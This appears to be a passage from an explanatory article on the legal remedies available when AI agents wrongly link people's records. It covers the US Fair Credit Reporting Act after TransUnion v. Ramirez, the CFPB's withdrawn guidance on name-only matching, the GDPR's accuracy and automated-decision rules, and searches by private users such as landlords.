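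Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. The Court held that only 1,853 of them could sue over the inaccuracy, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The false alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files, which five of the nine justices didn't consider a concrete harm. So a person may be unable to claim damages in federal court for a false link in a database until somebody passes it on, and by then they may already have lost a job or a flat because of it.

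Later in 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the act, issued an advisory opinion saying that a company that matches records by name alone is not following reasonable procedures. Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal* lists that opinion among the guidance the bureau has since withdrawn, and Cooley's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking* dates the withdrawals to May 12, 2025. The bureau gave the general reason that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so reduces the burden of compliance. The accuracy requirement is in the statute and hasn't changed, so a person can still argue in court that name-only matching violates it, but she can't cite the bureau's opinion as current guidance.

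#### Data protection law in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more organizations. It requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. A false link puts one person's facts into another's file, which makes the data about at least one of them inaccurate. A person can demand a correction and require the organization to restrict its use of the data while it checks.

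A separate rule gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes, but they come with safeguards, which generally include the right to have a person review the case. The rule would clearly apply to an agent that stopped someone's benefits without human involvement.

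The word "solely" makes it unclear whether the rule covers an official who approves whatever the agent proposes. The EU's Court of Justice reduced that doubt in 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a match probability that officials routinely accept, but the court was not asked about that.

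The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version of this rule in a 2025 act, which permits more automated decisions if the safeguards are in place. Even the stricter rule may not have helped the child benefit claimants, since HMRC says its staff made every decision. Staff involvement doesn't settle whether HMRC met the accuracy requirement. The data protection regulator told The Detail that it was considering information about the scheme.

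### When the user is a private person

None of these laws was written for someone who asks an agent to find out about a tenant, a job applicant or a new boyfriend.

Suppose an American landlord wants to know whether an applicant has ever faced eviction. If he buys a report from a tenant-screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, and he has to tell her if he rejects her because of the report. If he has an AI agent search court records for her name, he probably has no duties to her under that act, because he is neither selling reports nor using one he bought. The company that supplies the agent could arguably count as a seller of reports, but that is unsettled. The matching act doesn't apply, because no government agency is comparing records to decide on a benefit.

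In Europe, a landlord who lets flats as a business would have to comply with the GDPR. The regulation exempts "purely personal or household" activity, so someone who privately looks up a person they are going on a date with is likely to be exempt. They would lose the exemption if they posted the results online for everyone to see.

A person the agent confuses with someone else may have a claim for defamation if the user repeats the falsehood, or in some cases for discrimination. These remedies come after the damage, and she can't seek them unless she knows what happened. For example, an applicant who gets no reply can't dispute a court record wrongly linked to her if she has never seen it.

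Suppose the landlord has several good applicants. Wrongly rejecting one costs him perhaps 20, since he can take the next, while accepting a tenant who really has been evicted for not paying costs him 2,000. Counting only his own costs, he should reject her if there is more than a 1% chance that the eviction record is hers and that she was evicted for not paying. If losing the flat costs her 1,000 and he counts that too, the threshold rises to 34%.

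An agent can't make the landlord care about the harm a wrong link could do to the applicant, but it can avoid presenting a link with a 5% chance of being correct as a fact. It can report the probability that the conclusion is true, list the details that don't match, and suggest that he show her the record before he decides. She may be able to quickly show whether the record is hers by giving her date of birth.
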